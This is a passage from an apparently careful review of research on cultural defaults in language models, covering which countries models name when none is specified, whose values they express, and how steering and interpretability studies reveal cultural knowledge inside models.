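Here p and q are the two distributions and m is their average. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they share no answers. When the participant says "that", the divergence is about 0.08 between English and Chinese speakers, but 0.53 between English speakers and GPT-5.1. The model differed much more from either group than the groups differed from each other.

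The reported average divergences between models and people range from 0.30 to 0.66. Only some models came close to people, and only in the condition where the participant says "this". That condition is arguably the easiest, because it doesn't require taking another person's viewpoint or deciding what counts as far away.

Much of the gap comes from models answering "all of the above", which meant that all three plates were still full, although someone had just emptied one. This made up between 12% and 84% of the models' answers, while at most 1% of people chose it. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't understand that "this" and "that" exclude each other. But the prompt specified a reply format that listed all four option numbers, which may have encouraged the answer.

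The models' answers were also unstable. In a pilot with the same prompt and a mix of 20 questions, Gemini gave "all of the above" 7% of the time in English, compared with 36% to 58% in the table's four conditions. The figures for Qwen3 Max are also unreliable because its reported percentages, which should total 100, add up to between 74 and 116.

Clearer wording helped some models. In English, Claude named the two plates that people usually name in 34% of its answers when the participant said only "that", and in 80% when the participant added "of yours". So Claude could often work out which plates were left, and much of its difficulty seems to have come from the word "that".

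No model reproduced the differences between English and Chinese speakers. The researchers go further, concluding that the models show no cultural differences and fall back on English-centred reasoning. The first claim fits Gemini, whose answers were almost the same in both languages, but not Claude, which followed the other person's "this" in 62% of its English answers and none of its Chinese ones, the opposite of the human pattern. The evidence for English-centred reasoning is weak because most of the models did not resemble English speakers either.

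### Typical examples in five languages

To people who live among robins, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (2025), Gupta, Haarer and colleagues compared such judgements in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Portugal. They took the human data from five older studies in which people named as many members of a category as they could. Items that more people named counted as more typical. The eight categories included fruit, sports and professions.

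The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, in each language to answer as a 35-year-old from a corresponding country. The model rated every item from 1 to 10, and the researchers correlated its ranking of the items with the human ranking. The average correlation was 0.74 for French, 0.69 for English, 0.46 for German, 0.44 for Spanish and 0.17 for Portuguese.

The amount of training text does not explain this order well. By one estimate, English makes up 28% of the text and French 2.9%, about as much as Spanish (2.8%). German has the smallest share, at 1.8%, but did slightly better than Spanish. The result for Portuguese is hard to interpret because the people in that study were children, some as young as three, while the model answered as an adult.

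The comparisons between languages test more directly whether the model mainly reflects a dominant culture's knowledge. When prompted in German or Spanish, the model gave answers that correlated more strongly with those of the English-speaking Americans (above 0.58) than with those of the Germans or the Spaniards. This would be expected if the model had learned mainly American ideas of what is typical and repeated them in other languages. But the comparisons between languages used only items that appeared in all five studies, such as 12 fruits and six items of clothing, while those within a language used every item. The shared items are probably better known, so their order may have been easier to predict.

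In some categories, GPT-4o-mini also gave more similar answers across languages than people did. For fruit, the median correlation between two languages was 0.89 for the model and 0.42 for people. For musical instruments, it was 0.81 for the model and 0.41 for people. But for clothes and sports, the model's answers varied more across languages than people's did. If the model applies one standard of what is typical to all five countries, it does so only in some categories.

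The tasks also differed, since people named whatever came to mind while the model rated items from a list. A German might name apples first because they are common in shops, but rate pears as equally typical fruit. A better test would give the same task to the model and to adults in every country, and would include languages from outside Europe.

### Differences that words leave out

Even a model that perfectly matched how people use words could miss some cultural variation. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion drawings from an online game. Players in 236 countries and territories had 20 seconds to draw one of 344 everyday concepts. Most concepts had a few recurring forms, with a median of two. For example, some people drew a whole pizza and others drew a slice.

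The researchers built a network linking countries whose people drew concepts in similar ways. It showed clear regional groups, such as South America, the post-Soviet countries and the English-speaking world. They then built a second network from multilingual word embeddings. Similarities between countries in the World Values Survey matched the drawing network 32% more closely than the word-embedding network.

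That comparison puts words at a disadvantage because the researchers represented each country by its main language, which makes Spain and Mexico identical in the network of words. Some differences in the drawings may also have little to do with concepts, since one of the splits was between fish facing left and fish facing right. In addition, 41% of the drawings came from the United States.

Still, the drawings show that people can use equivalent words but picture different things. Pera and colleagues compared the drawings with word embeddings, not language models, so we don't yet know how much of this variation a model trained on both text and images would learn.

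## Which country a model chooses when none is named

What people eat every day depends on where they live. When a question about everyday food doesn't name a place, a model can answer in general terms, ask for more information or pick a country. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) told models to pick a country. The models' choices are one way to study their cultural defaults.

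The researchers' test, CROQ, has 1,320 questions, 20 on each of 66 subjects such as etiquette, legends and film industries. Each question has the words "in region/place" instead of a place name, and the prompt instructs the model to choose the place itself and be brief. The researchers put the questions to eight models in 24 languages, which gave 31,680 answers per model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then listed the places in each answer. Its lists were correct for about 98% of a sample of 264 answers, but the sample covered only English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque.

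Most answers were about a country or region where the language of the prompt is official. The table shows this share for each model, along with how often the model named Japan when the prompt was not in Japanese and the United States when it was not in English.

| Model | Prompt language is official there | No place identified | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 1,136 | 811 | 944 |
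| Magistral Small | 73% | 2,485 | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 71% | 1,502 | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 69% | 877 | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 887 | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 2,063 | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,853 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43% | 4,815 | 936 | 2,064 |

Japan leads in five models, ties with the United States in one and trails it in two, so the "all" in the paper's title is an exaggeration. Still, the two countries account for roughly a third of the answers about places where the prompt language is not official. Across the eight models, Japan has 13,261 mentions and the United States 9,518, followed by India and China with about 3,900 each.

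The comparison favors Japan because its total includes 2,893 mentions from English prompts, while the United States total excludes its 2,028. Across the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan's lead shrinks to 10,368 mentions against 8,782, and each country is ahead in 11 languages. Japan would still lead in Llama and Qwen if we removed one mention of it for every English question. Its lead in the other three models is less certain.

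### Differences by language and topic

In CROQ, the language of the prompt is the only clue to where the user might live. The share of answers about places where that language is official ranged from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. Models also named more different places in languages with more text online. On average, a model named 157 different places in English and 38 in Amharic. Across the 24 languages, the average number of different places had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

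Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggest that a lack of training text makes the answers narrower. Some narrowness is sensible, since most Amharic speakers live in Ethiopia, while an English prompt could come from almost anywhere. But where speakers live doesn't fully explain the pattern, because most Japanese speakers also live in one country, and only 59% of the answers in Japanese were about Japan.

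The choice of country also depended on the topic. The United States came ahead of Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. Greece stood out on beliefs, China on politics and France on history, while South Korea came third on media and entertainment. A fixed habit of answering "Japan" would not explain these differences. The models seem to choose a country partly because it is well known for the subject.

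### What a forced choice can show

Telling the model to choose a place makes the test easy to score, but most real requests don't include that instruction. If asked only for a wedding speech, the model might write about weddings in general, or about an American one without mentioning the United States. CROQ therefore shows which country a model names when told to choose one, which may differ from the country its answers reflect otherwise.

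People choose unevenly too, and CROQ has no human baseline. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*. They asked 100 people in the United States and six models to write about a successful country of their choice. Among the people, 47% chose an Asian country, 21% a North American one and 8% an African one. The models chose Asian countries 57% to 100% of the time. This suggests that Americans asked for an example often choose a foreign country, and the models did so even more often.

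The result was different when Arunasalam and colleagues asked for ten famous Olympic swimmers. Asian swimmers made up a larger share of people's answers (28%) than of any model's. One model, or two different models, can thus appear to favour opposite parts of the world when asked for examples from different subjects.

CROQ counts the countries that models name but does not grade what they write about them, so it cannot establish whether models name Japan because they know more about it, because it is famous, or because they rely on stereotypes. If knowledge were the reason, answers about Japan should be more accurate and detailed than answers about other countries. If stereotypes were the reason, the same few customs should recur in answers to different questions. The differences between topics fit fame best, but a famous country could also be one that models know well or stereotype. Researchers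 could test these explanations by having people from Japan and several less frequently named countries grade the answers CROQ has already collected.

### Before and after post-training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also examined when in training the preference appears. They compared eight open models before and after post-training, using only English. On average, post-training raised mentions of Japan from 148 to 341 and of the United States from 299 to 343. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight models, but mentions of the United States fell in four, so the sharp shift that the researchers describe towards both countries was consistent only for Japan.

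The base models, which have not been post-trained, also failed to give a usable answer far more often than the post-trained ones (243 times on average, against 13). Relative to the number of usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from about 14% before post-training to 26% after it, while mentions of the United States stayed between 26% and 28%.

Post-training often makes a model's answers less varied, as Murthy and colleagues found with colours. If it had only strengthened existing preferences, the United States should have gained the most, because it was ahead of Japan in six of the eight base models. Something in post-training seems to increase mentions of Japan in particular. It can also increase mentions of other countries. In Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentions of China rose from 32 to 310. This counts against the researchers' view that post-training makes models alike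 wherever they come from.

The base and post-trained versions of each model got different prompts. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so their prompt included worked examples in which the answer chose a country. The researchers counted answers that repeated one of these countries as unusable. They also gave this prompt to three post-trained models, which still favoured the United States and Japan. The difference in prompts is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the shift, although it may have affected its size.

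The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, also publish versions from the middle of post-training, which allows a closer look. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Each cell of the table gives the number of mentions of Japan, then of the United States, in replies to the 1,320 English questions.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
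|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 35 / 186 | 395 / 212 | 478 / 171 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 35 / 186 | 453 / 213 | 386 / 289 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 64 / 97 | 130 / 520 | 163 / 566 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 61 / 216 | 361 / 390 | 221 / 368 |

The biggest changes came with supervised fine-tuning. The first two models share a base version that gave no usable answer to 608 questions, but those missing answers can't explain why mentions of Japan rose from about 5% of usable answers to 32% in Olmo-3-7B. OLMo-2-7B moved mostly towards the United States. Models from the same developer can therefore default to different countries, and the example answers used in fine-tuning are an obvious possible cause.

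### The culture funnel

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examined such training data by using Command A, an open model, to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets. The labels recorded whether an item had cultural content, such as a custom, a holiday or a local dish, and which place it was about.

In CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web pages for pretraining, 65% of the items had cultural content. The share was 12% in Dolci, a supervised fine-tuning dataset from the makers of OLMo, and 18% in UltraFeedback, which is used to train models to prefer better answers. It was 0.8% in OpenThoughts, a dataset for training models to reason. The researchers describe the share as shrinking at each stage of training, although it is slightly higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci.

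The share fell partly because of the choice of subjects, since mathematics makes up 42% of the labelled items in Dolci. But it also fell within subjects, for instance from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci for the humanities and arts.

Part of that fall may come from the method. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from CulturaX but only the prompts in the post-training data, and a long document is more likely to contain a cultural reference than a short question. A fairer comparison is with ShareLM, a collection of real conversations with AI models, where the researchers also labelled only the users' messages. The share there was 24%, twice that in Dolci, so cultural references seem to be more common in real users' messages than in the prompts of this training data.

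The labels for culture are also rough. Agreement between Command A and the majority of human annotators ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators did not agree with one another much more. Agreement on labels for places was higher, from 0.49 to 1.

Those labels do not explain the preference for Japan. India is the most frequent place in the cultural content of both CulturaX and Dolci. In the English part of CulturaX, the United States leads with 18%, followed by India with 8%, and Japan is not in the top five. The cause could still be in Dolci's answers, which the researchers did not label. Some of the data is synthetic, so a model that already favoured Japan may have written examples that OLMo then imitated. Counting the countries in those answers would test this.

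A lack of cultural content can't fully explain a new preference. It might make a model lose knowledge of some countries or mention them less often, but it would not by itself make the model choose Japan more often than the United States.

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether more cultural data helps, using Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. Further training on only the cultural items from a translated version of Dolci hardly changed its score on NormAd, a test of social norms (up 0.2 points), and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. Training on all the data with the labels added to each item raised the NormAd score from 65.4 to 73.4 compared with the same training without labels, but lowered the score on the everyday questions of *BLEnD* by one point. The labels also described the subject, task and language of each item, so the cultural information may not explain the gain.

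### Western items in Asian-language sentences

Japan leads in CROQ, whereas earlier research found Western defaults. Some of that research measured something different. For *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) collected 19,530 names of people, dishes, drinks, places, authors and sports clubs, each associated with an Asian culture or with the West. They took sentences from social media in nine Asian languages, removed such a name from each, and measured which names four open models were likely to put in its place.

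Some sentences called for an Asian item, such as one about what the writer has to try in Korea. Others were neutral, such as one about what the writer is going to eat today. For each sentence, the researchers compared every Asian item in a sample with every Western one:

bias score = pairs in which the Western item is more probable / all pairs

A score of 0% means the model always chooses the Asian item, and 50% means it chooses each side equally often. In sentences that called for an Asian item, most scores were between 30% and 40%, although a model that took the context into account should score close to 0%. Scores were only slightly higher in neutral sentences.

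This is good evidence that the models make too little use of the context, but weaker evidence of a Western default, because the Asian item won most of the comparisons. Some Western items may also have won because they are famous. A name like "lasagne" is common in many languages, so it can be more probable than the name of a little-known local dish even in a sentence where it makes no sense.

Qwen2.5-72B did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The developers of all four models keep their training data secret, but Naous and colleagues found that models tended to do better in a language if their vocabulary included more pieces of text in its script. This suggests that those models had been trained on more text in that language.

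### Whose values a model expresses

Most of the evidence for an American default comes from surveys of values, which are views about what matters in life and how people should behave. Values differ from concepts, so a model could match the veil with the honggaitou perfectly and still answer a question about work or family as a typical American would.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey on matters such as job security, thrift and national pride. The prompt told the model to answer as "an average person" and named no country. The researchers combined the answers into six scores, for individualism and five other dimensions, and compared them with published scores for six countries:

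distance = sum over the six dimensions of |model's score − country's score|

Five models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek) were closest to the United States. The newer DeepSeek model had a distance of 52 from the United States and 258 from China. With all eight models combined, the United States was the closest country (1,028), and Japan (1,675) and China (1,677) were the furthest. By default, then, many models don't express the values of the country they name most readily.

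These distances are rough, and each model was compared with only six countries. A one-point change in the average answer to one question can shift a dimension's score by 25 to 40 points. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came out closest to Iran, though few people would consider Iranian culture their default.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asked ten models 63 questions from two surveys in 11 languages. The answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They were neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that different models gave similar answers when the prompt named no culture, and that these answers were far from the values of many countries. The default may be better described as a mixture than as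 the values of any one nation.

The language of the prompt also matters. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked six models to imagine what ten random people would say about various issues. The prompt's language was the only clue to where those people lived. The researchers compared the share of imagined answers in favour with real survey results. In Dutch, five of the models gave answers closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. Three showed the same bias in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

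The newest evidence suggests that models default to a partly distorted picture of the United States. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how acceptable people find 150 kinds of everyday behaviour, once without naming a society and once for each of 90 societies. In three of the four models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States. In the fourth, the United States was the second closest.

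Eriksson and colleagues also compared the ratings the models gave when no society was named with the answers of people in the 90 societies. The United States ranked only between 4th and 24th in similarity. The models therefore defaulted to their own picture of American norms, which differs from what the Americans in the survey reported. Those Americans may not be typical, because the survey samples were mostly students.

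### What "dominant" should mean

The same model can appear to favour different cultures in different tests. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) analyses Gemma-2-9B and reports that models "default overwhelmingly to Anglophone cultures". In CROQ, the post-trained version of Gemma-2-9B named Japan 269 times and the United States 217 times. These results could both be true if the model assumes an English-speaking setting when nothing prompts it to choose, but often picks Japan when told to name a place.

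The same analysis found signs of shared concepts inside Gemma-2-9B. One pattern of internal activity, linked to tea, appeared for 18 of 22 countries, most strongly for England, China and Turkey. The model may use some of what it has learned about these countries only when the prompt names them.

The amount of training text is still the right measure of dominance for questions about knowledge, and Japan is dominant by that measure. Japanese makes up 5.2% of Common Crawl, about as much as Chinese and more than French or Spanish. But the amount of text doesn't determine how often models name a country. German and Russian each make up about 6%, yet the CROQ models named Germany 2,122 times and Russia 755 times outside those languages, compared with 13,261 times for Japan. These percentages don't include English text about Japan, which may be the source of much of what the models learned about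 it.

Researchers therefore need separate measures of how often a model names a country and whose values it expresses. Dividing cultures into Western and non-Western can't replace these measures. It would group Japan with Ethiopia, although Japanese has about 1,600 times as much text in Common Crawl as Amharic. A model that did well on Japanese customs and badly on Ethiopian ones would get a middling non-Western score, which would hide the effect of how well each culture is documented.

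## Knowledge that appears only when the culture is named

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there. GPT-4o had evidently learned the fact, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it. These questions compare the model's default answer with what else it knows, whereas CROQ tested only which countries models name by default.

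### The explicit–implicit gap

The researchers built a test of 11,974 questions about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each question has two options, one of them American. Some questions are about the user's likely name, such as Sergey or Bill, or the city where the user probably lives. Others are about food, customs and laws, such as whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here".

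For Turkey, the explicit prompts were in English and began with "I live in Turkey", while the implicit ones were in Turkish. The explicit–implicit gap is the difference in how often a model picks the local option:

gap = accuracy with explicit prompts − accuracy with implicit prompts

On average, GPT-4o picked the local option for 89.2% of explicit prompts and 77.6% of implicit ones, a gap of 11.6 percentage points.

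Each cell of the table shows the gap, followed by the gap that remained when the implicit prompt began with one local word, such as "baklava", "lira" or "Istanbul" for Turkey. All the models except GPT-4o are open.

| Model | Bangladesh | France | Russia | Turkey | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-8B | 0.68 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.08 | 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.57 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.39 | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.44 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
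| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.43 / 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.34 / 0.09 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.35 / 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.23 / 0.09 | 0.29 / 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.12 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.34 / 0.16 |

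Within a model family, larger models had smaller gaps. Post-training can change which country a model names, but it did not create the gap, which is already large in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

The formula compares an English prompt with one in another language, so a model that processes Bengali poorly will show a large gap for Bangladesh regardless of what it has learned about the country. This probably explains much of Aya-8B's 0.68 gap. Since the explicit score can't exceed 1, Aya-8B must have picked the local option for at most 32% of the Bengali prompts, far less often than random guessing would. The figures for Aya-8B are also inconsistent, since the five gaps in its row average 0.30 but the average scores the researchers report elsewhere give a gap of only 0.07.

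GPT-4o's gaps have another cause. Without a named country, it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Declining is sensible when someone asks where they live and gives no clue, but the formula counts it as a failure. If GPT-4o declined questions about the United States at these rates, it left about a third of them unanswered, which would be enough to produce its whole gap of 0.34.

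The column for the United States is also hard to reconcile with an American default. A model with that default would pick the American option in English even when the prompt named no country, so its gap would be near zero. On prompts that named no country, Gemma-2-9B picked the American option for only 52% of the English ones and the Turkish option for 56% of the Turkish ones. Both scores are close to chance, so Gemma seems to have had no strong default in either language.

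Adding one local word to the prompt closed much of the gap in most cases. Some of this improvement is trivial, because starting a prompt with "Istanbul" almost reveals the answer when the choice is between Istanbul and Chicago. Naming only the user's language also worked well for some models. The sentence "I am currently speaking Turkish", or its equivalent for the other languages, raised Gemma-2-9B's average from 60% to 84%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 56% to 65%.

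### Advice about everyday situations

Two-option questions may understate how much a model's answers depend on whether the prompt names the country. *The Culture Within* tested this with 9,261 situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party in Indonesia, where people usually open gifts later. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B either chose between two actions or wrote free-form advice. Two other models compared the written advice with the documented custom.

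Naming the country raised the models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points when they chose between options, and by 15 to 23 points when they wrote advice in their own words. Even with the country named, only 58% to 75% of the written advice fit the custom. When the prompt named no country, the advice fit the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points.

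The researchers also tested prompts that named the country but stated a false custom, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of advice that fit the real custom fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen. To test whether the models still represented the real custom, they blocked the false sentence from influencing the rest of the computation. On the situations used in this experiment, Llama's score rose from 18% to 58%, almost the same as without the false sentence in the prompt. Gemma's rose from 14% to 67%.

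This is stronger evidence of unused knowledge than the explicit–implicit gap, because the prompt's language and the named country stayed the same. It also shows that relying on explicit prompts is risky. The models used a stated custom in much the same way whether it was true or false, so a user's stereotype or an error in a retrieved document can displace what a model has learned. Training on examples with false customs raised the score in such cases to 85–93%, including for countries not in the training examples.

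Models do not always apply a custom well, even when the prompt describes it accurately. *CCBENCH* (2026) tested models on health questions in which the user only hints at a cultural background. Models were better at avoiding stereotypes than at working non-Western values into their advice, and they did poorly at the latter even when the prompt spelled out the relevant norm. In the birthday example the custom is the answer, but in a health question the model has to work out how the custom should change the advice.

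### What naming the country costs

Naming the country in a prompt can make open-ended writing more repetitive. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 writing tasks, such as a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish, and collected 30 responses to each. They measured repetition as the average embedding similarity between responses to the same task. When the prompt named the country, similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. The change for GPT-4o is about the size of the margin of error, so it may be due to chance.

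Some loss of variety is expected when a user names a country, since 30 stories set in Turkey should have more in common than 30 stories set anywhere. Stereotyping is a more serious problem. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o rated responses with a named country as more stereotyped. But it also rated the responses without one as less faithful to the local culture, so they avoided stereotypes partly by leaving the culture out. No one from the countries concerned rated the responses.

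### Adding the culture inside the model

The researchers tried to get local answers without mentioning the country in the prompt. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers, or activation, for every piece of text. The researchers recorded these numbers in Gemma-2-9B at the end of two sets of prompts. One set named the country and led to local answers, while the other asked the same questions without the country and led to non-local ones. Subtracting one average from the other gives a steering vector:

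steering vector = average activation with the country − average activation without it

While the model answered a new question, they added the vector to its activation at one layer:

new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

Here α sets the strength of the push, usually 2. The method worked best at layers 21 to 27.

The table shows how often Gemma picked the local option. The last column gives the share of the gap between "unaided" and "told the country" that steering closed. For cities, this is (0.87 − 0.47) / (1.00 − 0.47), or about 76%.

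| Questions | Unaided | Steered | Told the country | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.47 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 76% |
| Names | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 50% |
| Food, customs and laws | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 36% |
| *CulturalBench* | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 36% |

A vector computed only from the questions about names worked about as well on the other questions, and slightly better on cities (0.90). So the vector must carry something more general than a preference for certain names. But steering recovered much less of the difference on customs than on places, and the scores are probably slightly inflated because the researchers picked the layer and strength that worked best for each country.

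Steered responses varied more than responses to prompts that named a country. GPT-4o also judged them less stereotyped in every language but French and more faithful in every language but Turkish. Most of these differences are within the margins of error. The clear exceptions are fewer stereotypes in English and greater faithfulness in Bengali.

The sample responses suggest that the vectors are imprecise. When the researchers asked in English for a local dish and added the vector for Turkey, Gemma wrote a recipe for muhammara and called it Syrian. With the vector for Russia it chose Ukrainian borscht, and with the one for Bangladesh it described Bharatanatyam, a classical dance from southern India. These are only a few examples, but in each the model chose something from roughly the right region but the wrong country. Steering also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,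 by 2 to 4 points, and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 8 to 11 points.

### One mechanism for several cultures

A vector for Turkey taken from English prompts raised the share of Turkish answers to questions in Turkish from 56% to 76%, while one taken from Turkish prompts raised it to 70%. The model therefore seems to use the same internal representation of Turkey in both languages. If it adapted its answers separately in each language, the English vector should have had little effect on questions in Turkish.

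The researchers then averaged the vectors of the other four countries and added the result while Gemma answered in Turkish. The share of Turkish answers rose from 56% to 68%, although none of those vectors came from prompts about Turkey. One explanation is that the average vector makes the model adapt to the user's culture, while the language of the prompt determines which culture that is. Another experiment is consistent with this explanation. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, naming a country and changing the language both took effect between layers 23 and 30, though changing the language had a weaker effect.

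The average vector could also just mean "not American", since one of the two options was always American. In the two-option test, subtracting the vector rather than adding it produced the most American answers to English questions, as this explanation predicts. The researchers therefore ran a second test with five options, one per country. Adding the average of the other countries' vectors raised Turkish answers to Turkish questions from 29% to 44%, and American answers to English questions from 22% to 37%. A vector that only meant "not American" would have lowered the share of American answers. The average probably contains both signals, but adding it still worked much less well than naming the country, which brought scores to about 85%.

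### English or language-neutral representations

A mechanism shared by several languages could work internally in English or in a form that belongs to no language. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined this in Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. They asked it to translate single words, such as the French "fleur" into Chinese, and used the "logit lens", which converts the activation at a middle layer into a word as if it were the model's final output. In the middle layers, the English word "flower" was usually more probable than the Chinese word, which became more probable only in the last few layers.

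Llama-2 may translate into English first. Wendler and colleagues favor the interpretation that its middle layers represent concepts rather than words, but in a form closer to English than to other languages. The experiment used mostly common nouns with simple equivalents, so it doesn't show what happens to a concept that English lacks.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small closed model from Anthropic, completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. They broke its activity down into features, which are patterns that people can often link to a meaning. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features and inserted "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym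 in whichever language it was using, so the "synonym" features are not specific to English.

English still had a special role, because the features for "large" were more strongly linked, directly, to the English word than to its translations. Lindsey and colleagues describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output. Their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

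Newer work suggests that shared representations don't depend on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different mixtures of five languages and used entropy to measure how evenly each feature was active across languages. Features were most multilingual in the middle layers, whether English made up 90% of the training text or 20%. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) decoded words from the inner layers of an audio model given English recordings and prompts, and found that 53% were English and 39% were Chinese.

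The middle layers still encode the language of a sentence. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B the same 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French. In the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of the Spanish and Portuguese sentences had activations closest to the average for their own language. This is evidence against purely language-neutral middle layers, but the languages could still share concepts. If the model adds the same "Spanish" signal to every Spanish sentence, those sentences will cluster together even if the rest of the activation represents meaning the same way in each language. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites an experiment consistent with this explanation, in which researchers changed the language and the concept independently.

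Representations that languages share can still favour particular cultures. "Small" and "large" are opposites everywhere, but a wedding dress is typically white in some places and red in others. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) use the wedding dress to illustrate how learning a second language might change a model's English concepts. They trained 40 small models that differed only in their training text and random starting values. Some learned only English, and others also learned one of eight languages, including Chinese, Persian and Indonesian.

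Mukherjee and colleagues aligned the models' representations using 3,000 common English words, then compared where 1,000 other concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white or individual versus collective. Bilingual models differed from English-only models more than English-only models differed from one another. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers, and they remained when both kinds of model were trained on the same amount of English. The second language therefore changed English concepts in the layers that other studies describe as language-neutral. The researchers did not test whether these changes match what speakers of the second language associate with the concepts.

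A model with language-neutral representations can still assume a culture. In *The Culture Within*, naming the United States changed the activation less than naming any other country, in all three models. This means that with no country named, the models were already close to the state they reach when the prompt names the United States. The more a country's name changed the activation, the more it improved the advice, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. However, Gemma-2-9B showed no clear American default on names and cities in the earlier result, which suggests that such assumptions depend on the subject or the model.

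### Overlap between cultures inside models

*Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong et al., 2025) presents Culturescope, a method for decoding what a model associates with a culture while it answers a question. The model first answers, for example naming the island of Zakynthos as a popular holiday spot for Greeks. The researchers then insert the activation for that answer into a second prompt, which makes the model list related cultural items, and they discard items that have little to do with the question. Adding the remaining items to the original prompts raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on *BLEnD* from 48% to 55%, so the items were relevant and the model had not made full use of them.

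Yu and colleagues use the lists to measure "cultural flattening", in which a model blurs one culture into another. They first calculate how distinctive each item is for each culture:

distinctiveness = (count − expected count)² / expected count

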